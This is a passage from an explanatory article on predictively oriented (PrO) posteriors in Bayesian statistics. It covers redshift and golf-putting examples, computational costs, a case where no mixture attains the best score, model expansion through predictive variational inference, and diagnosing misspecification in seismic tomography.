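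The largest test used real data on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars to predict redshift, the stretching of an object's light, from its brightness and colours. The model was a regression with 21 coefficients, and both posteriors used log loss and the same learning rate. The ordinary posterior's forecast intervals were too narrow in the tails, particularly at nominal levels above 90 per cent. The PrO posterior had better coverage and a lower cross-validated log loss. Redshifts are strongly skewed but the regression assumes normal noise, so a mixture over parameter values had a lot of room to improve the fit.

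The golf-putting example shows how to read the PrO posterior, though it has no held-out score. The data record the distance and outcome of 5,988 putts by professional golfers, and the model is a logistic regression of success on distance. The ordinary posterior was so concentrated that its forecasts resembled a plug-in prediction. The PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. On the probability scale, the posterior for this effect had one peak for very short and very long putts and two for those in between. McLatchie and colleagues suggest that the data may contain two groups of golfers. A single curve of a different shape could explain the pattern equally well, because the average of two logistic curves is itself a single curve of success against distance.

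### Costs

A PrO posterior cannot be updated one observation at a time, as a Bayesian posterior can, so the forecaster must return to the full dataset whenever new data arrive. The PrO posterior also has no explicit formula, and standard MCMC does not apply directly because the objective depends on the whole distribution. McLatchie and colleagues instead simulate a group of parameter values that influence one another, using 16 to 256 of them in the regression and classification tests. They describe this as demanding, sensitive to settings such as the step size, and infeasible in high dimensions without better algorithms.

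The computation has since become easier for some models. Liu and colleagues found that changing one line of an existing algorithm for ordinary posteriors makes it compute PrO posteriors. They also proved that the log-loss problem has exactly one solution if the likelihood is positive, bounded and continuous in the parameters and the prior density is positive. Javeed and colleagues converted the search over distributions into an equivalent problem with $n+1$ unknowns, one per observation and one for normalisation. They solved it accurately for up to 4,096 observations and 100 candidate parameter values. Each step averages over all the candidate values, so models with many parameters remain difficult.

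A PrO posterior gains nothing from mixing when no mixture beats the best single model. In the Gaussian example with a true variance of 0.25, the best mixture and the best single model are both 0.318 nats from the truth. The theorem also assumes independent observations from one distribution, so it does not cover test data from a different one.

### When no mixture attains the best score

The second case of the theorem assumes that a best mixture exists and that its weights have a finite KL divergence from the prior. Javeed and colleagues constructed an example with three possible outcomes in which this fails. The third outcome has a true probability of 2/3, but the model gives it $(1+\theta^2)/4$, which is always below 1/2 because θ lies strictly between −1 and 1. The best forecast that mixtures can approach gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Reaching it would require putting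 half the weight on θ = −1 and half on θ = 1, which the model excludes.

Each individual model is at least 0.048 nats worse than this limit, so mixing still helps. Javeed and colleagues proved that the PrO forecast can approach the limit even though no mixture reaches it. Their bound on the excess loss is the sum of the effect of sampling error, the numerical error of the solution, and a term that trades off closeness to the limit against the penalty for leaving the prior. With a suitable penalty, the excess in this example is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The forecast converges, but the weights drift towards the two excluded endpoints instead of settling on a distribution within the allowed range.

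The classification test has the same feature. Predicting certain labels perfectly requires a logistic regression with an infinitely steep slope, so finite mixtures of ordinary logistic regressions can only approach the best forecast. The forecast can converge without the parameter weights having a stable meaning.

### Expanding the model

Many statisticians, including Gelman and Shalizi, would respond to a bad fit by changing the model and applying Bayes' rule again. For example, they might let a coefficient differ between people. If the larger model contains the true distribution, Aitchison's guarantee holds again, under the usual conditions on the prior and the computation.

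The two approaches are closely related. Suppose the model is $N(\theta,1)$ and the fitted distribution over θ is $N(\mu,s^2)$. The averaged forecast is then $N(\mu,1+s^2)$, which is the plug-in prediction from a normal model with unknown mean and unknown variance of at least 1. *Predictive variational inference for flexible regression models* (Kock, Sisson and colleagues, 2026) generalises this. It builds on Lai and Yao's predictive variational inference (2024), which chooses a distribution over θ from a convenient family by the score of its averaged forecast, with a penalty that keeps the distribution close to the prior or the ordinary posterior.

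Kock and colleagues use a mixture of $K$ bell curves, with weights $\omega_k$, means $\mu_k$ and covariances $\Sigma_k$. In a linear regression with noise variance σ², the averaged forecast at an input $x$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\omega_k\;N\!\left(x^\top\mu_k,\;x^\top\Sigma_k x+\sigma^2\right)$$

This is also the plug-in prediction from a mixture of $K$ regressions whose noise varies with the input, so the average over a small model is a point estimate of a larger one. Kock and colleagues then let the distribution over θ change with $x$, so that each regression can get the most weight in a different region. The analyst can then see how the original coefficients would have to vary with $x$ to predict better.

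Expansion can fix faults that no mixture can, such as a noise variance that is too large. Subject knowledge may also suggest a better model, as in the golf example. In their 2002 article, the source of the putting data, Gelman and Nolan assumed that a putt succeeds if its angle is accurate enough for the ball to reach the hole. Their model has one parameter, the spread of the golfers' errors in angle, whereas the logistic regression has two. The table compares the fitted percentages of successful putts.

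| Distance (feet) | Observed (%) | Logistic regression (%) | Geometric model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 85 | 96 |
| 5 | 59 | 72 | 58 |
| 10 | 34 | 42 | 31 |
| 20 | 16 | 5 | 16 |

The geometric model's total log loss on the 5,988 putts is nearly 100 nats lower. It fits the data without a second group of golfers, so the two peaks in the PrO posterior probably result from using the wrong curve. They were still a useful warning that the logistic regression was inadequate.

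McLatchie and colleagues argue for their method over the most obvious way to expand the model, a Bayesian mixture. A mixture needs priors for the number of components and their weights, and it multiplies the number of parameters. Its component labels are also interchangeable, so a component's parameters have no fixed meaning. The PrO posterior keeps the original parameters and their prior. This argument is weaker against an expansion with a clear scientific meaning, such as the geometric model.

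Sometimes nobody knows how to expand the model, or doing so would take too much work. In seismic tomography, which reconstructs the speed of waves underground from their arrival times at sensors, an alternative model may require new physics and new numerical methods. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the PrO posterior with the ordinary posterior to look for signs that the current model is wrong. For models that are quick to simulate and fit, they turn the comparison into a formal test by repeating it on datasets simulated from the fitted model. Seismic models are too slow for that, but a visual comparison of the two posteriors distinguished a correct model from ones that placed the sensors in the wrong locations.
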